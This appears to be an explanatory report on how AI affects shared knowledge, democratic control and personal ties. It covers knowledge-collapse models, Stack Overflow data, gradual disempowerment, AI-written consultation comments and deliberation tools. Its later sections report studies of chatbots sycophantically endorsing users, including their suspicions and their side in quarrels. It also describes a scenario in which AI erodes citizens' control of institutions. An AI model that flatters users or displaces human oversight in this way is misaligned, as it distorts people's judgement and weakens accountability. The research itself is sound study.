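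A cap would be risky even if the model were right. According to the formulas for very large communities, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the collapse threshold whenever a sudden collapse is possible. A regulator who aimed for the best level but set the cap 25% too high would therefore cause a collapse, and nobody knows the real numbers to within 25%. A cap would also withhold good advice from people who need it now, such as patients, for a benefit that depends on the model being correct.

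In the model, a safer alternative is for people to share what they learn more widely, which always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But the protection grows slowly, because each doubling of the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the collapse threshold by the same amount.

### What the critics dispute

In the model, everyone in a generation is identical and makes decisions for only one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts, who teach and correct others because that is their role, whether or not they need the answer themselves, so AI advice doesn't remove their reason to contribute. Even a small, steady supply of knowledge from them would keep shared knowledge from ever falling to zero.

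This is mathematically correct, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for knowledge produced by AI. But a community could still end up with very little knowledge, and better personal advice would still reduce that knowledge. The supply of experts also isn't fixed. Today's experts were once beginners who had to work things out for themselves, so a generation that skips that stage may produce fewer experts.

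Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, although the whole result depends on it. They expect it to vary widely, because doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning, while someone fixing a spreadsheet may stop as soon as the chatbot's answer works. Measuring it will be hard. Researchers could compare firms that adopt AI assistants at different times, but this would show changes only in public contributions, not in private effort.

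Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the basic assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, whose predictions any biologist can use. The assumption is false for mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention an AI search that discovered faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and recent AI systems that prove theorems.

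An extension of the model allows for such cases by having AI add a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. More accurate personal advice still reduces the total. But Acemoglu and colleagues vary AI's contribution and the accuracy of its advice separately, whereas in practice the same progress in AI improves both. If AI's own discoveries grow fast enough, shared knowledge can rise even as people make less effort. Mathematics is an especially favourable case because a computer can check a proof. The original assumption is more plausible for knowledge that comes from practical experience in a changing world, such as whether a town's advice on water filters still fits its pipes, which nobody can check in the same way.

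AI may also help people share what they learn. A programmer who would never have written up a fix can ask a chatbot to turn it into clear instructions for others. Kallel and El Louadi argue that this could add to public knowledge even as people put in less effort overall. They regard better pooling of knowledge as a much more promising remedy than a cap on AI accuracy, because no company wants to make its product worse and governments would struggle to agree on how to measure accuracy, let alone limit it. Incentives favour pooling, but someone still has to check what people share.

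### When one AI does the pooling

It also matters who pools people's beliefs. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from everyone's beliefs and gives everyone its combined answer. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and gets no more. People then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, including the AI. Eventually everyone agrees, and the researchers compare that final belief with the plain average of all the original evidence.

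Even without AI, this process can give the majority too much influence in a divided society. Suppose a majority of 75 people and a minority of 25 talk mostly among themselves, with links within a group seven times as likely as links between groups. By the model's formulas, the majority's evidence gets 87% of the influence on the final belief, when its fair share is 75%. An AI that gave the minority more weight in its training could correct this, but the right weight depends on how divided the society is and how much each group uses the AI, which developers don't know exactly.

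The main theorem shows that if the AI updates slowly enough, there is a range of training weights that improves the final belief, whatever the degree of division (within set limits) and however much each group uses the AI. This is because a slow-updating AI keeps more of the original evidence. There is essentially no such range if the AI updates too fast, because it then learns from beliefs that the majority has already shaped and passes the distortion back to people.

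A fast-updating AI can still improve beliefs in a particular society if its developers happen to choose suitable weights. The theorem also sets a demanding standard, because the range of societies has to include very divided ones. For the groups of 75 and 25, it has to include societies where links inside a group are more than 60 times as likely as links between groups. And slow updating looks good partly because, in the model, no new evidence arrives after the start. If the town's water changed, an AI that took years to update would keep giving people the old answer.

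Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compared a single global AI with local ones. In this version, each of two groups has first-hand evidence about only one of two topics, as farmers might know about crops and a port about shipping. A local AI for each topic, trained on the group that knows about it, always improves beliefs compared with having no AI. Replacing the local AIs with one global AI makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. For example, a global AI that gives more weight to the farmers does better on crops and worse on shipping.

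That last result depends on the global AI giving each group the same weight on every topic. Real language models don't have to do this, since developers can train a model to rely on farmers about crops and on sailors about shipping. The theorem is therefore a better argument for weighting sources by what they know than for breaking up large AI systems. The researchers also leave out competition between several global systems, which they suggest for future work.

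### The decline of Stack Overflow

The knowledge-collapse model predicts that people will contribute less to public knowledge where AI answers their questions well. The best-known test uses data from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and anyone can read the answers. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Those sites included some in regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, which makes other explanations for that early fall less likely.

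The decline since then has been far larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these monthly totals:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17,938 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |

The July figure is 99.3% below the site's peak in March 2014. AI can't be responsible for the whole fall, because ChatGPT appeared more than eight years after that peak, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. The early comparison with similar sites is good evidence that AI sped up the decline, but there is no equally good estimate of its effect in the years since.

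The type of question has changed too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from an average of about 33% of the total before chatbots to 6.7% three years after chatbots arrived. The code in the remaining questions also became more complex. Earlier studies summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that newer users with few ties to the site accounted for most of the initial decline, while experienced contributors stayed active. This fits Robbins's view that experts have other reasons to contribute.

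The public might have lost little if chatbots had taken over only the routine questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions that supports this more hopeful view. Questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT's release. But the data end in 2023, and by July 2026 the site was receiving fewer questions of all kinds in a month than that increase, so the gain can't have lasted there.

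A smaller site shows how easily other causes can be confused with the effect of chatbots. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a forum for developers who work with the cryptocurrency Ethereum, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). Cryptocurrency markets slumped at the same time, and an earlier slump, from 2018 to 2020, had cut questions by 64% before ChatGPT was released. The data can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of the market.

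On Reddit, a much broader discussion site, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in requests for information over the first six months, and its estimate rules out a decline of more than 3.4%. Some earlier work found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities. Although six months is a short period and early chatbots were much weaker than today's, the result suggests that the early losses on Stack Overflow do not apply to public discussion in general. Programming was probably unusually easy for chatbots to take over, since people can check an answer by running the code.

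### Wikipedia

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that ChatGPT could closely reproduce with articles where its version was different. Among new, popular articles, those similar to ChatGPT's version lost more edits and readers after its release. This comparison is more informative than a before-and-after count because a general loss of interest in Wikipedia should have affected both kinds of article. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote both this study and the two economic models, so it isn't an independent test of their theory.

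*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) covers 25 years of the English Wikipedia, including the pages where editors set policies and organise their work. When ChatGPT appeared, edits to these pages immediately fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, and edits to the discussion pages attached to them fell by 25%. Edits to the discussion pages of ordinary articles rose by about 11%. The study found no evidence that the long-term trends changed. Because it used article edits as the baseline, it doesn't show whether people edited articles less.

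*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) presents a different feedback model, in which both people and AI can add to a public archive. It tracks the size and quality of the archive, the skill of people and of AI, and how often people consult AI. Depending on the settings, the archive can grow healthily, decline or go through cycles. One of the main influences is how strictly moderators screen AI-written material. When the researchers fitted the model to Wikipedia, they found more additions by AI and fewer by people after ChatGPT's release. The model can describe what happened, but other models might too, and the fit doesn't establish that AI caused people to contribute less.

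### Lost or only moved

Counts of questions and edits measure contributions, not the knowledge that the models describe. A programmer who once posted a question on Stack Overflow may now solve the problem with a chatbot and record the answer in a company's private files. Kallel and El Louadi point out that public counts look the same whether knowledge has disappeared or moved somewhere private. Knowledge that has moved may still be lost to the public, since a student or a rival firm can't read a company's files. But if a chatbot learns from its private conversations with users, everyone who uses it may benefit.

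The figures also can't be used to calculate the missing elasticity. Questions fell sharply, but nobody knows how much the reward for effort fell. Many people who stopped posting may be working as hard as before on more difficult problems.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest looking for an eventual decline in the quality of AI advice as AI systems run out of new human knowledge to learn from. So far, AI for programming has improved even as activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply, which is evidence against a fast decline. This evidence doesn't test the original model, in which the accuracy of AI is set outside the model, and which predicts that people will lose the general knowledge they need to use AI.

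A more direct test would follow problems that are new to both people and AI, such as faults in newly released software. Researchers could measure how long a correct solution takes to become public, and whether chatbots can give one before any person has published it. Waiting times on existing forums are only a rough substitute. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours after chatbots arrived, but that may be because the people still asking there are the ones whose questions a chatbot couldn't answer.

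## Judging whether citizens keep control of collective decisions

Residents can know how much lead is in their water and still have no say in what is done about it. An assessor has to follow decisions from the first complaint to the last appeal to judge whether citizens keep control.

### Five stages to check

| Stage | What to check | How AI could weaken control | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
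| Setting the agenda | Whether problems that residents raise reach the council | Officials look only at what a vendor's software flags | Software finds complaints that officials overlooked |
| Deliberating | Whether the people affected hear and answer one another's reasons | Machine-written comments drown out real ones | Translation and summaries let more people follow the debate |
| Choosing | Whether voters, or people they can remove, make the choice | Members approve a recommendation they can't assess | Members get a second analysis to set against the ministry's |
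| Carrying out | Whether officials do what the council decided | The system applies a rule nobody voted for | Auditors can check every bill instead of a sample |
| Contesting or reversing | Whether people can appeal, and a later council can change course | Nobody can explain a refusal, or do the work without the system | Residents get help writing an appeal |

If citizens lose control of one stage of a decision, their control of the other stages can become nearly worthless. For example, residents who vote freely between two pricing plans have chosen very little if the same vendor's software wrote both. An assessor should also select decisions to examine at random from the council's minutes, because councils tend to show visitors the ones on which they consulted most.

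A case from Porto Alegre, Brazil, shows why the stages need separate checks. In 2023 the city's council passed the first law written entirely by a language model, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024). The law dealt with who pays for stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after they had voted. Elected members kept control over passing the law and could still repeal it, but they debated the text without knowing where it came from.

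### Information, machinery and principles

The journal version of that review, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (2025), divides AI's effects on democracy into epistemic, material and foundational impacts. Epistemic impacts change how well citizens can make informed choices about representatives and policies. Material impacts affect the machinery of democracy, such as voter registration and the drafting of laws. US activists, for example, have used a tool called EagleAI to challenge large numbers of voter registrations on thin evidence. Foundational impacts affect the principles democracy rests on, including accountability and the spread of power. In one of the review's examples, an airline tried to avoid blame for its chatbot's bad advice by calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, an argument that a ministry could also try.

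AI also has benefits in each category. It can explain policies to voters, help people deal with bureaucracy, and let governments take in the views of far more citizens.

The division helps keep an assessment from covering only misinformation, but it sorts impacts by what they affect, not by when they happen. A chatbot that misreports the council's plans has an epistemic impact whether residents read the error before the vote, when they can still object, or afterwards. The review also proposes no way to detect foundational impacts, which it describes as diffuse and long-lasting. It discusses the concentration of wealth and power, but not why governments serve their citizens.

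### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from that question. They think institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent, and that AI will reduce the need. Their argument has six premises:

1. Governments, economies and cultures mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
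2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Money buys political influence, for example, and political influence brings in more money.
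6. If people lose influence over all of these systems together, they may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

For governments, the second premise rests on three ways they depend on people. A government needs tax revenue, so it has reason to keep its people educated and productive. It needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. It also needs officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law.

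The first kind could weaken if AI companies came to pay most of the taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on its citizens' work and spending. If a tenth of them strike or emigrate, it loses about 8% of its revenue. If citizens' taxes provide only 20% of revenue and AI companies pay most of the rest, it loses about 2%.

Citizens can lose control of collective decisions without any AI system seeking power. A ministry automates to save money, and a country automates its defences because its rivals have. Elections might carry on while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) likewise predicts that concentrated wealth and power could leave democracy as only a façade.

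Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence is the comparison with oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their people much and often give them little say. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but overstates it by wrongly claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The comparison is relevant here because those citizens lack political power. Norway, a counterexample, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so income that doesn't depend on citizens' work evidently need not destroy institutions that are already strong.

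### Votes, property and AI advisers

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary generally sympathetic to the argument, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. For example, governments court retired people, who do little paid work, because they vote, and many citizens who pay no income tax vote too. But the commentary also argues that what influence ordinary people have comes largely from what they could do if a government ignored them, such as strike or rebel. Pensioners may be safe today because the police, judges and soldiers who uphold the constitution are people, many of them with parents who draw pensions.

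Defenders of the argument add that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. The example also counts against the argument, however, because English kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled in 1688.

Property is a second protection. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people would still own the assets that produce AI's wealth even if nobody earned a wage, and they could tax any income that AI systems kept for themselves. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, as its author concedes, so most would depend on redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues object that the state would then have economic power over its citizens, who once had some over the state. Ownership also depends on the state to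 enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends and can't find work would have no other income if they lost their assets.

The same critic expects people to have truthful AI advisers that warn them when a policy would hurt them and help them organise against it. Such advisers would make a real difference at the deliberating and contesting stages, but only if they serve the user rather than the company or ministry that supplies them, and if users prefer honest advice to flattery.

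The critic's most persuasive argument is that a few leaders and company owners would have every reason to stay in charge, so power might well concentrate in their hands, but it is hard to see why they would let themselves lose it. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI otherwise under control, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the sixth premise, but citizens would lose control of collective decisions whether a few people held power or no humans did.

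Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening, form movements and fight back, so the path may branch or reverse. This is a valid criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds. But if the third premise holds, strikes and boycotts lose force as automation spreads, so opposition would have a much better chance early than late.

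### Who would pay for the state

The comparison with oil oversimplifies how automation affects tax revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital. If governments expand public services in line with demand, automating more of those services increases the strain on public finances in 25 of the 27 member states. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the strain.

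A European government would therefore run short of money rather than gradually become financially independent of its workers. It would have to decide whom to tax while its citizens could still vote it out. *Position: Token Taxes* proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their people. But by the paper's own reasoning, the revenue from a successful AI tax would make a government less dependent on its citizens. Paying that revenue to citizens by a fixed legal formula might reduce this danger, as long as the government couldn't easily change the formula.

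Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AI systems can own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on giving AI agents a corporate form, replies that governments can tax such companies and redistribute their assets, but accepts that other kinds of lost power would need political remedies.

### What would count for or against it

No government yet runs mainly on AI, so nobody can test the whole argument. But researchers could already look for consequences of some of its premises.

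If governments serve people because they need their labour, policy should follow the opinions of working people more closely than those of people outside the workforce, even when both groups vote at the same rate. Finding no difference would count against this premise, though not decisively, because most people outside the workforce have relatives in it. A stronger test would be to track regions where income shifts quickly from wages to AI. If the argument is right, governments there will become less responsive, beginning with groups that have lost their bargaining power. The argument would be seriously weakened if citizens in those regions kept winning higher taxes on AI companies or forcing ministries to undo automation they disliked.

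Such comparisons will be crude. If researchers split the European Union's 27 members into two groups of 13, leaving one out, Lehr's rule implies that they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. A substantial loss of control could easily be smaller than that.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Complexity is the weakest of these measures because laws were hard to read long before language models existed. The influence of democratic procedures on outcomes is the most useful and the most difficult to measure. Counting AI systems in government shows how much work officials have handed over, but a council that often overrules its software may not have lost any control.

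### Disempowering patterns in conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people give up their own judgement to a chatbot. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. Researchers can seldom tell a person's true values from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

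| Pattern | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The typical severe case began with the user's own suspicion, for instance that colleagues were spying on them, rather than with a falsehood the AI invented. The chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built further on the answer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and fewer than 1% of those on software.

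Rates this low are hard to measure. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the initial screening missed around a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

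They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, though a change in who gives feedback could explain some of the rise. Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential than to others, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted value judgements that weren't really theirs, and these users often expressed regret.

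This weakens the hope that people will use AI advisers to defend their interests, because they may choose advisers that tell them what they want to hear. The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to score a chatbot's answers. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so this part of training did not correct the problem.

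The study is about individuals, so it can't show whether citizens have lost control of any institution. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two papers are not independent. A hypothetical example in the study shows its link to collective decisions most clearly. Someone who cares about a local forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates that person's view, the council receives an opinion the person doesn't hold.

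### AI-written submissions to consultations

The effort of writing a comment on a government proposal has always acted as a rough filter. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) argues that AI changes how much effort it takes to participate and could cause an "epistemic flood", in which institutions receive more input than they can properly process.

People were flooding public consultations with fake comments before AI chatbots became common. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student submitted using simple software. Many of the fake comments used the same few templates or obviously made-up names, which helped investigators spot them.

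Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health care for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the government's website before he withdrew them, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Politicians may not be much better at telling the difference. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower.

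Suppose a council receives 200 genuine comments on the water tax, 120 of them in favour. If an opponent adds 300 invented comments against it, support appears to fall from 60% to 24%. This will badly mislead the council if it counts comments. If it instead reads them for arguments it hadn't considered, it will lose time but may decide just as well, because repeating an objection doesn't add a new argument.

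It would be a mistake to search for AI-written comments in a public consultation and delete them. Public debate favours people who know the right vocabulary, and AI can help others turn everyday experience into an argument that officials will recognise, as Sharoff describes in a chapter of the handbook that *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces. A tenant who dictates her complaint to a chatbot and signs the result has taken part in the consultation. It would be better for the council to contact a random sample of the people named on the comments and ask whether they sent them and agree with what they say.

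Governments are also using AI to read responses to public consultations. In 2025 the Scottish Government tried a British tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials did. This is encouraging evidence that it can find common themes. A good test would also plant a few rare but important points among the responses and count how many appear in the summary.

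### Dependence on a few model providers

If residents use AI to write to officials, and officials use it to read what they receive, a few companies may supply the tools on both sides. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone by late 2025.

An assessor can measure concentration as the chance that two randomly chosen users depend on the same company, which is the reverse of the diversity measure D. If three companies have shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, that chance is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%. The assessor should calculate it separately for the public and for government offices, because a company with few ordinary users could still supply most of a country's courts.

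A town whose offices all use one model keeps a good deal of power if it can switch to another within a week, or if it runs a downloadable model on its own computers. Using three models may leave a town with little power if each is tied to records that nobody else can read. Because concentration alone doesn't show how much control a town has, the assessor should also ask an office to do a day's work with another provider and record which tasks it can't complete.

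### How the Habermas Machine works

AI could also give citizens more control. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations, need venues, payments and trained facilitators. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reports that these assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. It argues that AI can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil at a small extra cost per person.

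The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions rest on reasoned discussion. Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group first writes down a private opinion on a political question. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the most promising. The members then rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

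Across the experiments, with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population produced similar results.

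The 56% to 44% preference is modest, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The result matters mainly because software can serve thousands of groups at once. Several of the machine's developers, including Tessler, also co-wrote the review by Summerfield and colleagues, so the review's favourable account of the method isn't independent.

Local governments have begun to use simpler versions. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed the area's future on Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements and software groups those who vote alike. Participants submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, far more than a town meeting could have handled. Google's AI sorted the ideas into topics and summarised where people agreed. But the participants volunteered, so other residents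 may not agree on the same points.

Getting quieter people to contribute may help more than adding people. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on choosing arguments for deliberative polls, calculates that raising the share of people who write a reason from one in fifty to one in ten would make the collection of arguments as complete as making the electorate five times larger. Either change produces five times as many written reasons.

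### Whether consensus buries minorities

The voting rule in the Habermas Machine compares statements in pairs, and a statement that a majority prefers to every rival wins. In a group of five, three members who mildly prefer one statement outvote two who strongly object to it. Any protection for those two has to come from how the statements are drafted. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. Other AI summaries may do worse, since Enríquez and colleagues cite several studies in which such summaries under-represented minority views.

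An alternative is to adopt several statements instead of one. Summerfield and colleagues describe a method that uses language models to produce a set of statements with a mathematical guarantee of representation. Roughly, if 100 residents choose five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If any 20 residents share a view they all rate highly, at least one of them must be assigned a statement which that person rates as highly. This guarantee is fairly weak, and it would not cover ten tenants with a shared grievance unless the town adopted ten statements.

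An assessor can check whether the process overrode minority views by comparing how the smallest groups rate the final statement with how they rated the first draft. If average approval rises while theirs falls, the process has increased overall agreement by disregarding their objections. Sometimes that is what losing a vote means, but the town shouldn't then call the result a consensus.

### Who designs the mediator

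Whoever builds the mediator chooses the model, its instructions and the voting rule, and may also write the question. Any slant these choices introduce could be hard to notice. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, biased writing suggestions moved participants' opinions, and most participants didn't detect the bias. The same slant could also affect many discussions at once, whereas a biased human chair affects only one at a time.

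*Rules Before Oracles* proposes that deliberative polls select arguments by rules that people can audit and adjust, instead of relying on a model's unexplained choice. Publishing the rules lets an opponent of the council check the selection. The designer still has power, though, through the default settings, which most people will leave unchanged.

The effect of design choices is easy to measure. Researchers could give the same private opinions to several models under several reasonable instructions and count how often the winning statement supports a different side. If this happens in 30 of 100 runs, the designer has a great deal of influence over the outcome. Researchers should also run the same set-up repeatedly to find out how much of the variation is due to chance. People can ask for these tests without suspecting the council of bad faith.

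### Whether agreement leads to government

Even a perfect mediator covers only one of the five stages. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the researchers chose the questions, and no authority had to act on the answers. People may also agree more easily on a statement than on a decision that someone has to pay for. For example, "The town should have safe water at a fair price" would win wide support without settling who pays for the water.

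Some proposals go further and let AI help make the choice. Summerfield and colleagues mention a pilot in which AI models of the people affected voted on how to allocate donated food, and they note that using AI as a stand-in for people in important decisions remains controversial. High average accuracy would not make it safe. Suppose 550 of 1,000 residents support the water tax, and their AI delegates predict every vote correctly except those of 60 supporters in one neighbourhood. The tax loses by 510 votes to 490, even though the delegates are 94% accurate. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models away from formal decisions because much of the value of deliberation comes from people changing their minds as they listen, which a delegate can't do for them.

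*Rules Before Oracles* raises the larger hope that AI could free people from work and give them time to govern themselves. It adds that how people use spare time depends on the institutions around them. If councils ignore what citizens agree on in one assembly, few will spend that time on a second.

To find out whether AI-assisted deliberation gives citizens more control, researchers would have to track whether its recommendations become law and are carried out. They could ask several councils to name two issues each, then randomly pick one to send to an assembly whose recommendations the council has promised to respond to. They could then compare, for the two sets of issues, how often councils changed their decisions, whether officials carried those decisions out, and whether residents who disliked the results got them reversed.

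## Measuring effects on trust, hostility and personal ties

Citizens' assemblies only work if people who disagree are willing to meet and listen to each other. People learn to do this mostly in ordinary life, by making up after quarrels, spending time with friends and getting on with neighbours who vote differently. AI could affect all of this. Researchers have tested some of the possible effects in randomised experiments, but only on individuals and over days or weeks.

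### Chatbots that side with the user

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel tells only one side of it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorse what the user did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

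The headline result is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, which appears to be a gap in percentage points averaged over three sets of requests. For everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%. But these rates leave out the majority of answers, which took no clear position. When those are included, only about a quarter of the models' answers explicitly endorsed the user. In the forum test, the human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the poster, although individual readers would sometimes have excused the poster. The finding held when the researchers used online workers' judgements instead.

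Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed one of their own real quarrels with a chatbot that responded in one of these two ways. The table shows how people who received the sycophantic replies differed from the rest.

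| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live conversations, which are closest to ordinary use, willingness to repair differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Neither the tone nor the label changed the effect on participants' judgement.

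The main weakness of these experiments is that the other chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so it is unclear whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Criticism may therefore explain part of the earlier result, although blaming someone is not the same as refusing to apologise.

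Another way to get a baseline is to give some people no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this with 1,500 people making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot then gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot. Even a chatbot told to be more sycophantic did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% had expected the opposite.

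A biased adviser can evidently still point out facts that people missed. But people have less pride at stake in an investment than in a quarrel with a partner, so this result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless in personal conflicts.

### How common sycophancy is in real use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. About 6% of all conversations sought guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, so roughly one conversation in 550 contained sycophantic advice about a relationship. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and the criteria differed from those of Cheng and colleagues,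 so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

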